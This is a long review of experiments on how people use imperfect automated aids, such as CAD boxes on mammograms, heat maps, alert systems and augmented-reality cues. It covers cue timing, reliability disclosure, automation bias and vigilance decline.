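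Users can easily confuse the two kinds of map. In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a radiologist said that a heat map shows "how much it's suspicious in each spot". That is true of the lung-nodule map in RSNA's *AI improves lung cancer detection*, where a change from blue to red means a nodule is more probable, but not of a saliency map.

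A saliency map can still help by showing people where to look and by letting them check whether the classifier's decision has a sensible basis. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) gave some participants a score for each image and others the same score with a heat map. Among 48 Siemens factory workers inspecting images of circuit boards, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on faulty and on sound boards) was 88.6% with the score alone and 96.3% with the map. Among 113 radiologists looking for lung lesions, it was 79.1% with the score alone and 83.8% with the map.

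The radiologists found 90.4% of the lesions with or without the map, so their whole gain came from raising fewer false alarms, on about 23% of the lesion-free X-rays instead of 32%. With the map, they agreed with the software more often when it was right (82.1%, up from 72.4%) but overruled it less often when it was wrong (50.8%, down from 57.7%). The drop in overruling is uncertain because the software's accuracy figures imply that it was wrong on only five of the 50 X-rays. The factory workers overruled 96.9% of wrong verdicts with the map and 86.4% without it. Their maps highlighted places where a board differed from a faultless one, which is closer to showing where the target might be. Neither experiment included boxes, so knowing where to look may account for much of the benefit.

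A plausible explanation can also make a wrong answer more convincing. *Fool Me Once?* (2024), which compared written and visual explanations in a clinical setting, found that correct explanations misled people into agreeing with the AI when its answer was wrong. Explanations improved performance when their accuracy matched the answer's. In *Care to Explain?* (2024), Prinster, Mahmood and Saria found that physicians trusted AI advice on chest X-rays more when the explanation pointed to places in the image than when it showed similar past cases, whether or not the advice was correct.

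## Experiments on when the mark appears and what it says

A box can appear with the image, after the person has searched the image, or only when the person asks for the box. The timing changes how the box affects the search, even when the same aid produces it.

When marks appear with the image, people look at them early and look less at the rest of the image, as in the letter searches. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* describes an eye-tracking study in which radiologists with AI support looked longer at the areas the AI flagged and less at the rest of the breast.

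When marks come later, the person first searches the plain image and gives an answer, then confirms or changes it once the marks appear. The marks can't draw the person's eyes away during the first search, and they can still reveal a target the person overlooked. But the person has to look twice, may be reluctant to change the first answer, and may search less carefully because help is coming.

When an aid shows marks only on request, the person either asks to see all the marks on an image or clicks on a suspicious spot to see the aid's assessment of that spot alone. Clicking keeps most false marks out of sight and can help people judge what they have already found, but it can't correct a search error, because people don't click on a target they haven't noticed.

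### Marks with the image, afterwards or on request

Kunar compared these arrangements in two experiments, each with 20 students who had no training in reading mammograms. In each condition the students searched 1,000 mammograms, 100 of which contained a cancer. The aid was as accurate as in the 2017 mammogram experiments. It boxed 60 of the cancers, misplaced the box for 20 and drew no box for the other 20. It also put a box on a quarter of the healthy images, so only about one box in five marked a cancer.

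In the first experiment, the boxes either appeared automatically with the image or were available on request after the student had answered. Students requested them on only 34% of images, about as often for healthy images as for those with a cancer. With boxes on request, students missed 32% of cancers, compared with 26% with automatic boxes, but raised false alarms on 17% of healthy images, compared with 30%.

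False alarms probably fell because students saw fewer false boxes. A false box led to more false alarms when students had asked for the boxes than when the boxes appeared automatically. Students may have asked mainly about doubtful images, which would exaggerate this difference. Some students also made little effort. Kunar discarded all of one student's data and 14% of the responses, mostly those given in under a fifth of a second or after more than 30 seconds. Before the second experiment, Kunar urged participants to take their time.

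In that experiment, the boxes appeared either with the image or after the student's first answer. Students missed 21% of cancers when the boxes came later and 29% when they came with the image, with no reliable difference in false alarms. The improvement came from images with the box in the wrong place. When the box enclosed the cancer, students missed 11% of cancers if the box came later and 6% if it came with the image.

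Kunar's analysis gave equal weight to cancers with a correct box, a wrong box and no box, although correct boxes were three times as common as either of the others. If the overall miss rates of 21% with late boxes and 29% with boxes shown alongside the image are also simple averages, weighting them by how often each case occurred gives about 17% and 20%, a much smaller advantage for late boxes. On the same assumption, students missed about 26% of the cancers without a correct box when boxes came late, and about 40% when they came with the image. Students would then miss fewer cancers with boxes shown alongside the image than with late boxes if the aid correctly marked more than about three-quarters of cancers. This estimate assumes that people would behave the same way with a better aid, which Moher and colleagues' results make doubtful.

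Late boxes helped even when they were wrong. Students can't have searched the image thoroughly again, since they spent an average of 1.25 seconds on the first look and 0.52 seconds on the second. Kunar suggests that a late box convinced them that the aid had found something they had missed. They would then have answered "present" because of harmless tissue, and this would have counted as a hit because students didn't have to say where the cancer was. But the same trust should have produced more false alarms on healthy images with a box, and it didn't. A simpler explanation is that students had often found the cancer before the misplaced box could distract them.

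The signal-detection results are inconclusive. Overall d' did not change reliably in either experiment, although fewer misses with the same false-alarm rate should mean a higher d'. Kunar calls this puzzling. In the first experiment, the reported criterion was stricter with automatic boxes, although more hits and more false alarms would imply a looser one.

Showing marks only after a first reading also adds time. Yang, Gao and colleagues found that showing marks with breast ultrasound images shortened reading and improved the performance of both novice and experienced readers, according to Health Imaging's *CAD in concurrent reading mode boosts breast cancer detection, shortens read times*. They argue that a second reading takes too long, especially with large sets of images. An ultrasound scan of the whole breast gives the reader much more to search than a single mammogram, so the best timing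 may differ between the two.

### Whether expected help weakens the first search

If people know that marks are coming, they may treat them as a safety net. Du-Crow, Warren and colleagues (2019), in *Is there a safety-net effect with computer-aided detection (CAD)?*, tested this with 52 volunteers, who looked for small clusters of calcium deposits in artificial images resembling breast tissue. The volunteers had no aid in one condition, and in the other they searched first and then saw the aid's marks. The researchers tracked the eye movements of 48 volunteers.

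Eye tracking showed that the volunteers looked at less of the image before the marks appeared than they did when no marks were coming (p < .001), which is evidence that their first search was less thorough. By the end of the trial, they had found more of the marked targets than they did without the aid. The difference for unmarked targets could be chance (p = .38), so the experiment did not show that the less thorough first search made people miss more of them.

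Kunar argues that the better detection with late boxes counts against the safety-net worry, which is that people search less carefully when they expect help. But those experiments had no unaided condition, so they show only that late boxes can work better than boxes that appear with the image. Du-Crow and colleagues, by contrast, compared late marks with no marks at all. People might search less carefully when they expect a late box and still do better than they would if the box appeared with the image.

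A weaker first search would also distort a common measure of an aid's benefit. In an invented example, a reader finds 80 of 100 cancers when working alone, but only 76 on a first look when marks will follow, and 84 after seeing the marks. Comparing the answers before and after the marks suggests a gain of eight cancers, although the aid has added only four. Researchers need a separate unaided condition to avoid this mistake.

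### Clicking for a second opinion

Samulski and colleagues (2010), in *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support*, built a mammogram workstation that let readers click on any suspicious place. If the software had found something there, it outlined the region and showed a score for how likely it was to be malignant. The outline's color ranged from yellow for a low score to red for a high one. Readers could not display all the marks at once.

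Four screening radiologists and five other mammogram readers examined 120 cases with and without this help. Forty contained a cancer that the original screening had missed. The main measure was the average share of cancers that readers located correctly at false-alarm rates from 0 to 10%. It rose from 25.1% to 34.8% with the software (p = .012), and reading time barely changed.

Most of the improvement came from the readers who were not radiologists. Their average rose from 25.2% to 39.2%, while the radiologists' average rose from 24.9% to 29.3%, and one of the four radiologists got worse. The researchers also calculated the effect of averaging each reader's own score with the software's. The radiologists would have reached 32.7%, a little more than they achieved by combining the evidence themselves. This is weak evidence because there were only four radiologists, but it fits the earlier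 finding that people don't make full use of an aid.

Clicking also spared readers many false marks. The software had 546 available, about two per healthy image, and the average reader left half of them unopened. Conventional software at the time usually allowed about 0.5 false marks per image. Because false marks were less of a nuisance, the designers could set a lower threshold and catch more cancers.

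Of the 41 regions where the software had correctly marked a cancer, the average reader overlooked only five entirely, neither clicking on nor reporting them. This left plenty of scope to help readers judge the regions they had noticed. But a third of the cases contained a cancer, and the readers knew the approximate proportion, so they had good reason to click on many places. In ordinary screening they might notice or check fewer.

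A later study by Hupse and colleagues, from 2013, directly compared clicking with prompts that appeared automatically, and found that clicking worked better for detecting masses. Kunar makes a similar objection to this study, because cancers were common and readers saw some of the mammograms more than once. Kunar also reports that Hupse's readers made limited use of the marks, like the students who could ask for boxes. Repeated viewing is less of a problem in the study by Samulski and colleagues, where half of the cases appeared first with the software and half without it.

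A laboratory test found no such benefit. In *Suspicious minds*, Du-Crow, Astley and Hulleman (2020) had just over 40 volunteers look for calcium clusters in the artificial images from the safety-net experiment. Clusters appeared in 40% of the images, and the aid could mark 90% of those clusters. The volunteers found 67.3% of the clusters without the aid and 65.7% when they could click to see its marks, a difference that could be due to chance. They looked at about the same share of each image with and without the aid.

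The volunteers didn't click often enough in the right places, and a typical volunteer opened 15 of the 36 correct marks available. They often failed to notice the cluster at all, whereas the radiology readers had noticed most of the cancers but struggled to judge them. Clicking may therefore suit large, ambiguous masses better than tiny targets that are hard to find. The images also lacked the anatomy that helps a radiologist decide where to look.

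Another weakness was that a high score didn't make a mark more likely to be right. A real cluster's score reflected how many people had found it unaided in earlier research, so the hardest clusters got the lowest scores. The program drew scores for false marks at random from the same distribution. Volunteers still accepted high-scoring marks more often, which shows that a score can influence people, but the experiment didn't test how much an informative score would help them.

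In a second experiment, a score from 1 to 10 for the whole image also appeared below the image. The score was informative, since 28 of the 34 images that scored 10 contained a cluster. The volunteers spent longer on high-scoring images and less time on low-scoring ones. On images that scored above 7, they marked over a third more false targets but did not reliably find more real ones.

### "Cancer present" or "cancer likely"

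An aid can also give a verdict on the whole image without marking a location. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, tested whether this avoids the errors that conspicuous boxes cause. They ran four experiments, each with 36 to 39 untrained participants, in which a message beside the mammogram gave the aid's verdict.

| Experiment | Message for a suspected cancer | Message for other images |
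|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cancer Present | None |
| 2 | Cancer Likely | None |
| 3 | Cancer Present | Cancer Absent |
| 4 | Cancer Likely | Cancer Not Likely |

Participants searched 300 images, 30 of which showed a cancer. The aid flagged 20 of the cancers and 90 of the 270 healthy images, so "Cancer Present" was right only 18% of the time, and even "Cancer Likely" greatly overstated the evidence. "Cancer Absent" was right about 95% of the time, but applying that label to every image would have been right 90% of the time.

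Participants still followed the aid's mistakes, raising more false alarms on healthy images it had flagged and, overall, missing more of the cancers it had not flagged. People can therefore over-rely on an aid even without a conspicuous box.

They also missed more cancers when every image had a message than when only suspected cancers did (p = .007). The aid flagged the same number of images in all four experiments, so no message in the first two meant the same as "Cancer Absent" or "Cancer Not Likely" in the other two. An explicit all-clear may be more reassuring than no message. AuntMinnieEurope's *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?* describes eye-tracking evidence that fits this explanation, in which people reading mammograms looked at the cancers less often and for less time when AI wrongly gave the all-clear.

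Patterson and Kunar recommend testing the first experiment's design in clinics, with a definite message that appears only for suspected cancers, because that experiment had the fewest misses and no reliable difference in false alarms. The evidence for the definite wording is weaker than the evidence for showing no message on other images. Averaged over both ways of showing messages, "present" and "likely" did not differ reliably in misses. In the second experiment, participants missed more of the cancers flagged as "likely" than of those with no message. The researchers couldn't explain this result, which may have made the less definite wording look worse than it is. The experiments also used separate groups of participants and had no condition without an aid.

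### Telling users about the aid's mistakes

People might rely on an aid more sensibly if they knew its limits. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* tested a mild warning and a stronger one. The mild warning told participants that the marks could make them miss a cancer if used incorrectly, and it had little effect. The stronger one told them that the marks were often wrong and added, "Please IGNORE the CAD cues and DO NOT use them."

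The comparison group for the stronger warning read that the marks greatly helped people find cancers and had accurately predicted where the cancers were, and that participants should use them. Because these instructions were not neutral, the lower error rates after the warning could mean that the warning reduced errors, that the praise increased them in the other group, or both. The two groups missed about the same number of cancers when the box enclosed the cancer, so even people told to ignore the boxes seem to have benefited from the correct ones.

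Kunar, Montana and Watson (2024), in *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search*, tested the effect of telling people how often the aid marks cancers correctly. About 640 people recruited online each searched 200 mammograms, 12 of which contained a cancer. The aid correctly marked 4, 8 or 10 of the 12. Some groups learned this rate in advance, for example that the red box would highlight the cancer 83% of the time. Other groups used the aid without learning its rate, and a smaller group searched without an aid.

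Disclosing the rate had no effect on misses, but it increased false alarms for the two less accurate aids and lowered d' overall. The rate was also little help in interpreting a particular box. The last two columns below are calculated from the numbers of images in each condition.

| Cancers correctly marked | Effect of disclosure on false alarms | Boxes that enclosed a cancer | Images without a box that contained a cancer |
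|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | More (p = .02) | 7% | 2.8% |
| 67% | More (p = .002) | 14% | 1.4% |
| 83% | No reliable change | 17% | 0.7% |

Kunar and colleagues suggest that disclosure made people trust the aid too much. One reason might be that someone who read that the aid would highlight the cancer 67% of the time could easily have thought that two boxes in three were right, when only about one in seven was. But this misunderstanding should have caused at least as many extra false alarms with the 83% aid, where disclosure made no difference.

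The researchers also consider the opposite possibility, that people who learned of a low rate used the aid too little, and the comparison with the unaided group offers some support. People using the 33% aid raised fewer false alarms than the unaided group when the rate was not disclosed, but when it was disclosed, the two groups did not differ reliably on any measure. Disclosure seems to have removed a benefit of the aid, with no clear sign that it left people worse off than having no aid.

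One possible explanation is that people stopped finding the absence of a box reassuring because the aid found only a third of cancers. In this experiment, an image without a box was only about half as likely as the average image to contain a cancer, so people who ignored that evidence would call more healthy images suspicious. They had no such reason to ignore it with the 83% aid. Researchers could test this explanation by checking whether the extra false alarms occurred mainly on images without a box.

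The blunt warning may have reduced false alarms because it gave people a reason to doubt the boxes, while the accuracy figure may have increased them because a low detection rate made people doubt that images without a box were free of cancer. A better test of disclosure would be to tell users how often a box is right and how often an image without a box contains a cancer, since those are the odds they face when deciding.

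## How unreliable aids shift attention and trust

How often an aid's boxes are right is separate from how often images without boxes are clear, so people may respond to each separately. Joachim Meyer, who studies how people use warnings, used *compliance* for acting on an alarm and *reliance* for holding back when there is none. Someone reading a mammogram complies by inspecting a boxed area and being readier to report it, and relies on the aid by putting less effort into the tissue outside the boxes or into an image that has none.

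*On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* (Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, 2012) describes an ideal user whose compliance, or tendency to act on alarms, depends only on the positive predictive value, which is the share of alarms that are correct. The user's reliance, or tendency not to check while the aid is silent, depends only on the negative predictive value, which is the share of cases without an alarm that contain no target. False alarms lower the positive predictive value, so they should make people slow to act on alarms or inclined to ignore them. Misses lower the negative predictive value, so they should make people check more while the aid is silent.

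The two values can differ greatly when targets are rare. Suppose one image in 100 contains a cancer, and an aid marks 80% of the cancers and 10% of the healthy images. About 7.5% of the marked images then contain a cancer, compared with 0.2% of the unmarked ones. A user who went by these percentages would doubt nearly every mark but still be reassured when an image had none.

### False alarms can damage both responses

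Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this separation with 32 students, who used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a gauge below it for readings outside a safe range. Detecting these readings took some mental arithmetic, and they occurred on half of the 30-second trials.

One group had no aid, and another had a voice alert that was always right. The other two groups had alerts that were right on 60% of trials. One of these aids detected every failure but gave a false alarm on 32 of the 40 normal trials. The other gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students knew which kind of error to expect.

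| | No aid | Perfect aid | Many false alarms | Many misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d' for gauge failures | 3.03 | 3.20 | 2.04 | 2.61 |
| Time to report any failure | 0.82 s | 0.42 s | 1.91 s | 0.88 s |
| Time to report a failure the aid announced | – | 0.41 s | 1.69 s | 0.37 s |

Students with the miss-prone aid responded to its alerts as fast as those with the perfect aid, so the misses did not reduce compliance. They also caught 95% of the failures the aid missed. False alarms slowed responses to true alerts, and students with the aid that gave false alarms did worse on the gauge than students with no aid.

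So far this fits Meyer's distinction. But the aid with many false alarms never missed a failure, so its users could have ignored the gauge until an alert came, and they seem not to have done so. In the opening seconds of a trial, before any failure or alert, their average tracking error was 243, compared with 182 for users of the miss-prone aid and between 98 and 131 for the groups with a perfect aid or none. The difference between the two unreliable aids could be chance, but tracking was clearly worse with many false alarms than with the perfect aid. Dixon and colleagues conclude that false alarms damage both compliance and reliance.

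The tracking result may also have arisen because the students read the gauge in advance. They had good reason to, since this aid gave an alert on 72 of 80 trials and they had to judge whether each alert was true. Dixon and colleagues consider this explanation and point out that these students then took longer to decide, not less time. That doesn't rule out the explanation, because users of the other two aids could accept every alert without checking. The groups were also small, with about eight students each.

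Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005), in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, tracked people's eyes in a drone simulation and found a pattern closer to Meyer's. People watched the ground less when the aid often missed problems, and they were slower to look at the gauges after an alert when it gave many false alarms. According to Dixon and colleagues, the false alarms also shifted attention towards the gauges, but the study was too small to support a strong claim.

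Wiczorek and colleagues ran a test that was closer to visual search. Sixty students looked for a 3 in blurred grids of nine digits, each shown for two seconds. Half of the grids contained one. Before each grid, a red or green signal gave the aid's verdict. The researchers measured compliance and reliance as changes in the criterion, compared with blocks that had no signals:

compliance = criterion without the aid − criterion after a red signal

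reliance = criterion after a green signal − criterion without the aid

Changing the accuracy of green signals from 75% to 95% had no reliable effect on compliance, but the accuracy of red signals affected reliance. When red was right 95% of the time, people became more reluctant to report a target after a green signal. They showed no reliance when red was right 75% of the time, although green was right 90% of the time in both groups.

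One common explanation, that people notice false alarms more easily than misses, does not fit here because every trial had a visible signal and ended with feedback, which made both kinds of error equally plain. Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may fear missing a target more than raising a false alarm, in which case any loss of confidence would make them check more. False alarms are also not always more damaging than misses. In an experiment by Gérard and Manzey, which Wiczorek and colleagues cite, a few misses sharply reduced reliance, while compliance fell only after a larger drop in the positive predictive value.

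Relying less on an aid also has different effects in visual search than in the joystick experiment, where checking the gauge took attention away from tracking. In an image, checking the unmarked areas is part of the task, so an aid that people distrust may do less harm to detection of unmarked targets. This would help explain why the inaccurate circles in Moher and colleagues' letter searches barely changed detection of unmarked targets.

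False marks don't always have this protective effect. When volunteers searched mammograms for a single rare cancer in the experiments of Kunar, Watson and colleagues, nearly all the boxes were wrong, yet the volunteers missed many of the cancers on images without a box. A likely reason is that only 0.5% of the images without a box contained a cancer, compared with 10% of the grids that followed a green signal. People may learn to trust the absence of a mark when it is almost always correct, even if the marks themselves are unreliable.

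### The 70% rule

A much-quoted rule holds that an aid with a reliability below about 70% is worse than no aid. It comes from a 2007 synthesis by Wickens and Dixon, which Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, re-examined for the US Federal Aviation Administration. Reliability here means the share of all cases that the aid gets right:

reliability = (hits + correct rejections) / all cases

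Wickens and Dixon took 35 comparisons between aided and unaided performance from 16 studies. They scored a comparison +1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if significantly worse, and 0 if the difference was not significant. A few comparisons scored +2 or −2 because the study had also found a significant difference between levels of reliability. A straight line fitted to these scores against reliability crossed zero at 0.70, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.63 to 0.77.

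Scores of this kind depend heavily on how many people a study tested, because a large effect in a small study can count as zero. Rein and colleagues therefore used the size of each effect, in standard deviations. They also dropped studies without a suitable unaided comparison and added three others, which left 34 comparisons from 12 studies. Their line was

effect = 7.11 × reliability − 4.64

It crosses zero at 0.65, close to the original figure, but a million random resamplings of the data gave a 95% interval of 0.39 to 0.72. Reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation in the effects.

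Only two of the 12 studies had any results in which people did worse with the aid. Both came from the same research group and used simulated flying tasks, and one was the joystick experiment. Without those two studies, the data contain no crossing point. The table gives some of the comparisons that Rein and colleagues list.

| Task | Aid's reliability | Alerts or marks that were right | Effects of the aid |
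|---|---|---|---|
| Search of artificial displays | 67% | not known | +2.9, +3.2 |
| Search of other artificial displays | 75% | 23% | +1.0, +1.8 |
| Baggage screening by volunteers | 78% | 47% | +0.6, +1.2, +2.5 |
| Drone control, more false alarms | 64% | 67% | −0.8, −0.4 |
| Drone control, more misses | 64% | 94% | −0.7, −0.4 |
| Joystick and gauge, many false alarms | 60% | 56% | −2.4, −2.2 |
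| Joystick and gauge, many misses | 60% | 100% | −1.0, +0.4 |

Aids improved performance in every search task in the table, including one where the aid was less than 70% reliable. Participants in these tasks only had to search, whereas those in the drone and joystick experiments divided their attention between tasks. The searches were artificial or used volunteers, so the large gains may not extend to professionals. Still, the evidence for the supposed threshold comes almost entirely from tasks unlike searching an image.

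A single accuracy percentage is an especially poor guide to an aid's usefulness when targets are rare. Suppose five images in 1,000 contain a cancer. An aid that never marks anything is right 99.5% of the time but useless, because it misses every cancer. An aid that marks all five cancers and 350 healthy images is right only 65% of the time. It would fail the 70% rule, even though it finds every cancer and correctly leaves 645 images unmarked.

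The reliability percentage also depends on what counts as a case. Rein and colleagues calculated the reliability of software that warns air-traffic controllers when two aircraft are likely to come too close. It was 96% when they gave the software credit for rightly ignoring pairs that passed within about 25 nautical miles of each other, and 19% when they gave no credit for ignoring harmless pairs. Mammogram software has the same problem, because an image contains any number of harmless patches that the software could get credit for ignoring.

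The aid's hit rate and positive predictive value also did not reliably predict whether people benefited. A high false-alarm rate seemed to go with smaller benefits, but the trend reversed when Rein and colleagues removed four influential data points.

### Errors of omission and commission

*Automation Bias*, a paper on aircraft cockpits by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, uses the term for treating an automated cue as a replacement for seeking out and weighing information. This bias can lead to *omission errors*, in which people overlook a problem because the aid gave no warning, or *commission errors*, in which they follow a wrong instruction from the aid. In visual search, the equivalent errors are missing an unmarked target and reporting harmless tissue because it is marked.

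In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka compared people with and without an automated aid to find out whether omission errors come from the aid or from ordinary inattention. Eighty students tracked a target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map, and had to respond to 100 events over eight simulated flights. For half the students, an automated monitor announced events and recommended what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the monitor could err and that the gauges and map were always right.

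Of the six unannounced events, students with the monitor missed 2.44 on average, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the monitor also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the screen. The monitor still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those who didn't, because they did much better on the 88 events it handled correctly. The same trade-off occurs between marked and unmarked targets.

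The students underestimated the monitor. It announced 94% of events, but they estimated 81%, and they also underestimated how often its instructions were right. People can therefore rely too heavily on an aid when making a decision even while underestimating its reliability. Asking users how much they trust a detector may reveal little about whether they will check its marks.

Professional pilots are vulnerable too. Mosier and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with computerised displays fly simulated flights in which they could make both kinds of error. Making the pilots accountable for their performance did not significantly change the results. A later analysis of the data found that pilots who said they felt accountable anyway were more likely to check the automation against other information and made fewer errors. This doesn't show that feeling accountable prevents errors, because careful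 pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. When describing their decisions, pilots also tended to "remember" expected warning signs that had not been there.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to make omission and commission errors. Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. A plausible reason is that a wrong instruction gives trained people something to check, but nothing prompts them to check when the aid gives no instruction.

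In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argued that automation bias and *complacency* overlap, and that both involve a failure of attention. Complacency is the tendency to check an automated system too rarely, and researchers have mostly studied it in people doing several tasks. If the automation seems to be handling one task, people attend to the others and notice the automation's failures late or not at all. Parasuraman and Manzey found both problems in experts and novices, and concluded that neither practice nor instructions reliably removed them.

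On their account, attention can fail in two ways. A person may not look at evidence that contradicts the aid, or may look without taking it in. The eye-tracking studies of visual search similarly distinguish search errors from recognition errors. People may also notice the contradiction and decide that the aid is more likely to be right. Skitka distinguishes this discounting from a failure to check. The remedy would also differ, since asking people to look again would do little for those who have already seen the evidence and dismissed it.

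Not everything in this account applies to images. A gauge in Skitka's experiment returned to normal after ten seconds, so a student who looked too late could no longer respond, whereas a tumour stays on the screen and the reader can return to it. Most radiologists also have no second task, such as operating a joystick, while they read an image. Instead, different parts of the image compete for their attention, and the decision to stop searching causes the harm that infrequent checking causes in a cockpit. Conflict between tasks matters more in long monitoring sessions, where signals come and go.

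Evidence that stays visible helps only people who look for it. In the joystick experiment, the gauge stayed out of range for at least 18 seconds after a failure. Students using the miss-prone aid knew it would miss most failures, and they caught nearly all the ones it did not announce. Users of an accurate detector have much less reason to keep looking, so a single missed target cannot show whether the user trusted the aid too much or made a reasonable choice that turned out badly. This is why Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, call over-reliance "apparent".

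### Cues in headsets

Augmented-reality headsets display computer graphics over the wearer's view, so an arrow can keep pointing at an object as the head turns. Such a cue is hard to overlook and may cause *attentional tunnelling*, in which the wearer keeps attending to one place or source of information and neglects others.

*Fast, Accurate, But Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (Warden, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier experiments by Yeh and Wickens. In one, soldiers searched for possible enemy targets with an aid that was right about 85% of the time. An arrow in a headset helped them more than a hand-held display when the aid was right, but caused more trouble when it pointed to something harmless. Headset cues also made people worse at detecting uncued threats, even though those threats had a higher priority.

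Warden and colleagues tested headset cues with 56 students, who had to find one object among 48 small toy-brick constructions in a room, many of them similar. Students studied a picture of the target for five seconds and then searched with an arrow, a small map showing the target's location, a picture of the target that stayed in view, or no cue. The cues were always right for half of the students and wrong on 17% of trials for the other half.

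The arrow saved about ten seconds compared with searching unaided. When the cue was right, students in the less reliable group answered correctly 89% of the time with the arrow and 80% with the picture. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 13% with the arrow and 43% with the picture. The map led to almost the same drop as the arrow. According to Warden and colleagues, aids that help more when they are right also do more harm when they fail.

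It is less clear that people followed the arrow blindly. On the wrong trials, the cue led to a lookalike that differed from the target in two features, such as colour and shape. With the arrow, students had to compare the lookalike with a picture they had last seen several seconds earlier, whereas the picture cue let them compare the two directly, so some errors with the arrow may have been failures of memory. Rejecting the cue also took longer than accepting it. The real target was absent on these trials, so the correct response was to report that it wasn't there. With the arrow, students who did this took 41 seconds on average, compared with 11 seconds for those who accepted the lookalike.

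The target was absent in these trials, so they measured commission errors and cannot show whether an arrow makes people miss a real target elsewhere. *Enhancing Visual Search in Large Naturalistic Environments with Augmented Reality Cueing* (Warden, Dawkins and Johnson, 2025) came closer to testing this. Its 35 participants searched a wide virtual landscape for everyday objects, such as bottles and cans. When the cue was wrong, it pointed to empty ground while the target was somewhere else.

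That experiment compared single cues with pairs in which one cue showed the general direction and the other the exact place, such as an arrow and an outline around the object. Reliable single cues shortened searches by about four seconds compared with no cue. Across reliable and unreliable conditions, people took 6.8 seconds with one cue and 6.0 seconds with two, and their error rate fell from 7.4% to 5.0%. Pairs helped most when the target lay outside the initial view, because the arrow showed people which way to turn.

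Wrong cues led to more errors, even though people could see that there was nothing at the cued location. The increase in errors did not differ reliably between single cues and pairs. But each person had only six trials with each kind of cue, and about one of the six would have been wrong, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference. *Enhancing Visual Search Performance* (Warden, 2024), a dissertation with three similar experiments, found slightly more automation bias with pairs.

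Like Yeh and Wickens, Warden also included an occasional high-priority target that never had a cue. Participants showed only a trend towards missing it when cues were on. The soldiers at the virtual checkpoint also showed no clear overall drop in noticing civilians at a window. The evidence for tunnelling in recent headset studies is therefore weaker than the earlier experiments would suggest. Tunnelling is hard to measure partly because the target must be rare enough to be unexpected but common enough to give a precise detection rate.

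The errors in these experiments were also scripted. *Beyond the Wizard of Oz* (Wickens, Clegg and Ortega, 2024) instead tested 53 participants with cues from a real object detector. The cues were either always right or right 88.9% of the time, and the paper again reported harm from imperfect cues. Real detectors matter because their mistakes depend on how things look. A detector that confuses two similar vehicles will direct searchers to the object they are also most likely to mistake for the target.

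### Who benefits from an aid

Averages hide large differences between people. In Skitka's experiment, nearly a quarter of the students with the monitor followed all six wrong instructions, while one student followed none. One account of Bartlett and McCarley's results also assumes that people differ widely in how often they defer to an aid. A warning to trust an aid less would help people who defer too often but harm those who already defer too little.

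Searchers' ability matters as well as their willingness to defer to the aid. In Deza and colleagues' searches for armed figures, good searchers outperformed the neural network, but poor searchers did not, even with its boxes on screen. The boxes helped people get their eyes to a target within about three fixations, so poor searchers probably struggled with more than knowing where to look.

Signal detection theory predicts some of this difference. If an aid has a d' of 2.0 and its errors are independent of the user's, ideal use would raise a weak searcher's d' from 1.0 to 2.24 and a strong searcher's from 3.0 to 3.61. The weak searcher gains about twice as much without overtrusting the aid, and should end up slightly better than the aid alone. The poor searchers in Deza and colleagues' study fell short of that, which suggests that they overruled the network too often or tended to make the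 same mistakes as the network.

Researchers can also overestimate how much an aid helps weak searchers. Someone who scores badly in an unaided session may have been unlucky, and will tend to do better next time with or without an aid. Researchers can avoid this error by using one unaided session to sort people and another as the baseline for measuring the aid's effect. They would also need to test the same people with aids of different accuracy, because searchers who gain from following an accurate aid may lose the most from following an inaccurate one.

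## Automated cues in long watches for rare signals

In a *vigilance task*, a person watches for brief, infrequent signals over a long period, as a radar operator does when waiting for a faint blip. Warm, Matthews and Parasuraman (2009), in *Cerebral Hemodynamics and Vigilance Performance*, list other examples, including monitoring cockpit instruments and inspecting goods in a factory. Unlike a mammogram, which stays on the screen for as long as the radiologist wants, a blip can fade before the operator looks up. The person on watch also often knows where to look and has to keep looking, rather than deciding where to look and when to stop, as someone searching an image does. An aid can therefore help by indicating when a signal is likely, even if it marks no location.

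### Mackworth's clock

In the 1940s, the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study why radar operators missed signals late in their watch. Mackworth had people watch a blank clock face for two hours while a single hand moved round it in small, equal steps. Occasionally the hand made a larger jump, which they had to report. Detection fell by 10% to 15% in the first half hour and then more slowly for the rest of the session, a decline called the vigilance decrement.

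According to Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, Mackworth found that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline in vigilance, but urging people to pay special attention had no effect. The decline doesn't appear in every study, and *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* notes that it may be clearer in group averages than in individuals.

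### Why detection falls

One explanation, which Warm and colleagues favour, is that a continuous watch uses up a person's limited mental energy faster than they can replace it (*resource theory*). Other researchers blame monotony, which leads people to respond by routine and think about something else.

Grier et al. (2003) tested the monotony account with a watch designed to encourage routine: people pressed a button for every ordinary event and held back only for a signal. Detection declined both in this version and in one without that feature, and people found the two equally demanding and stressful. This favours the exhaustion account, although a dull task can also be stressful because staying with it takes effort. *Boring and Demanding*, a study of drivers monitoring a partially automated car, found evidence for both monotony and exhaustion as causes.

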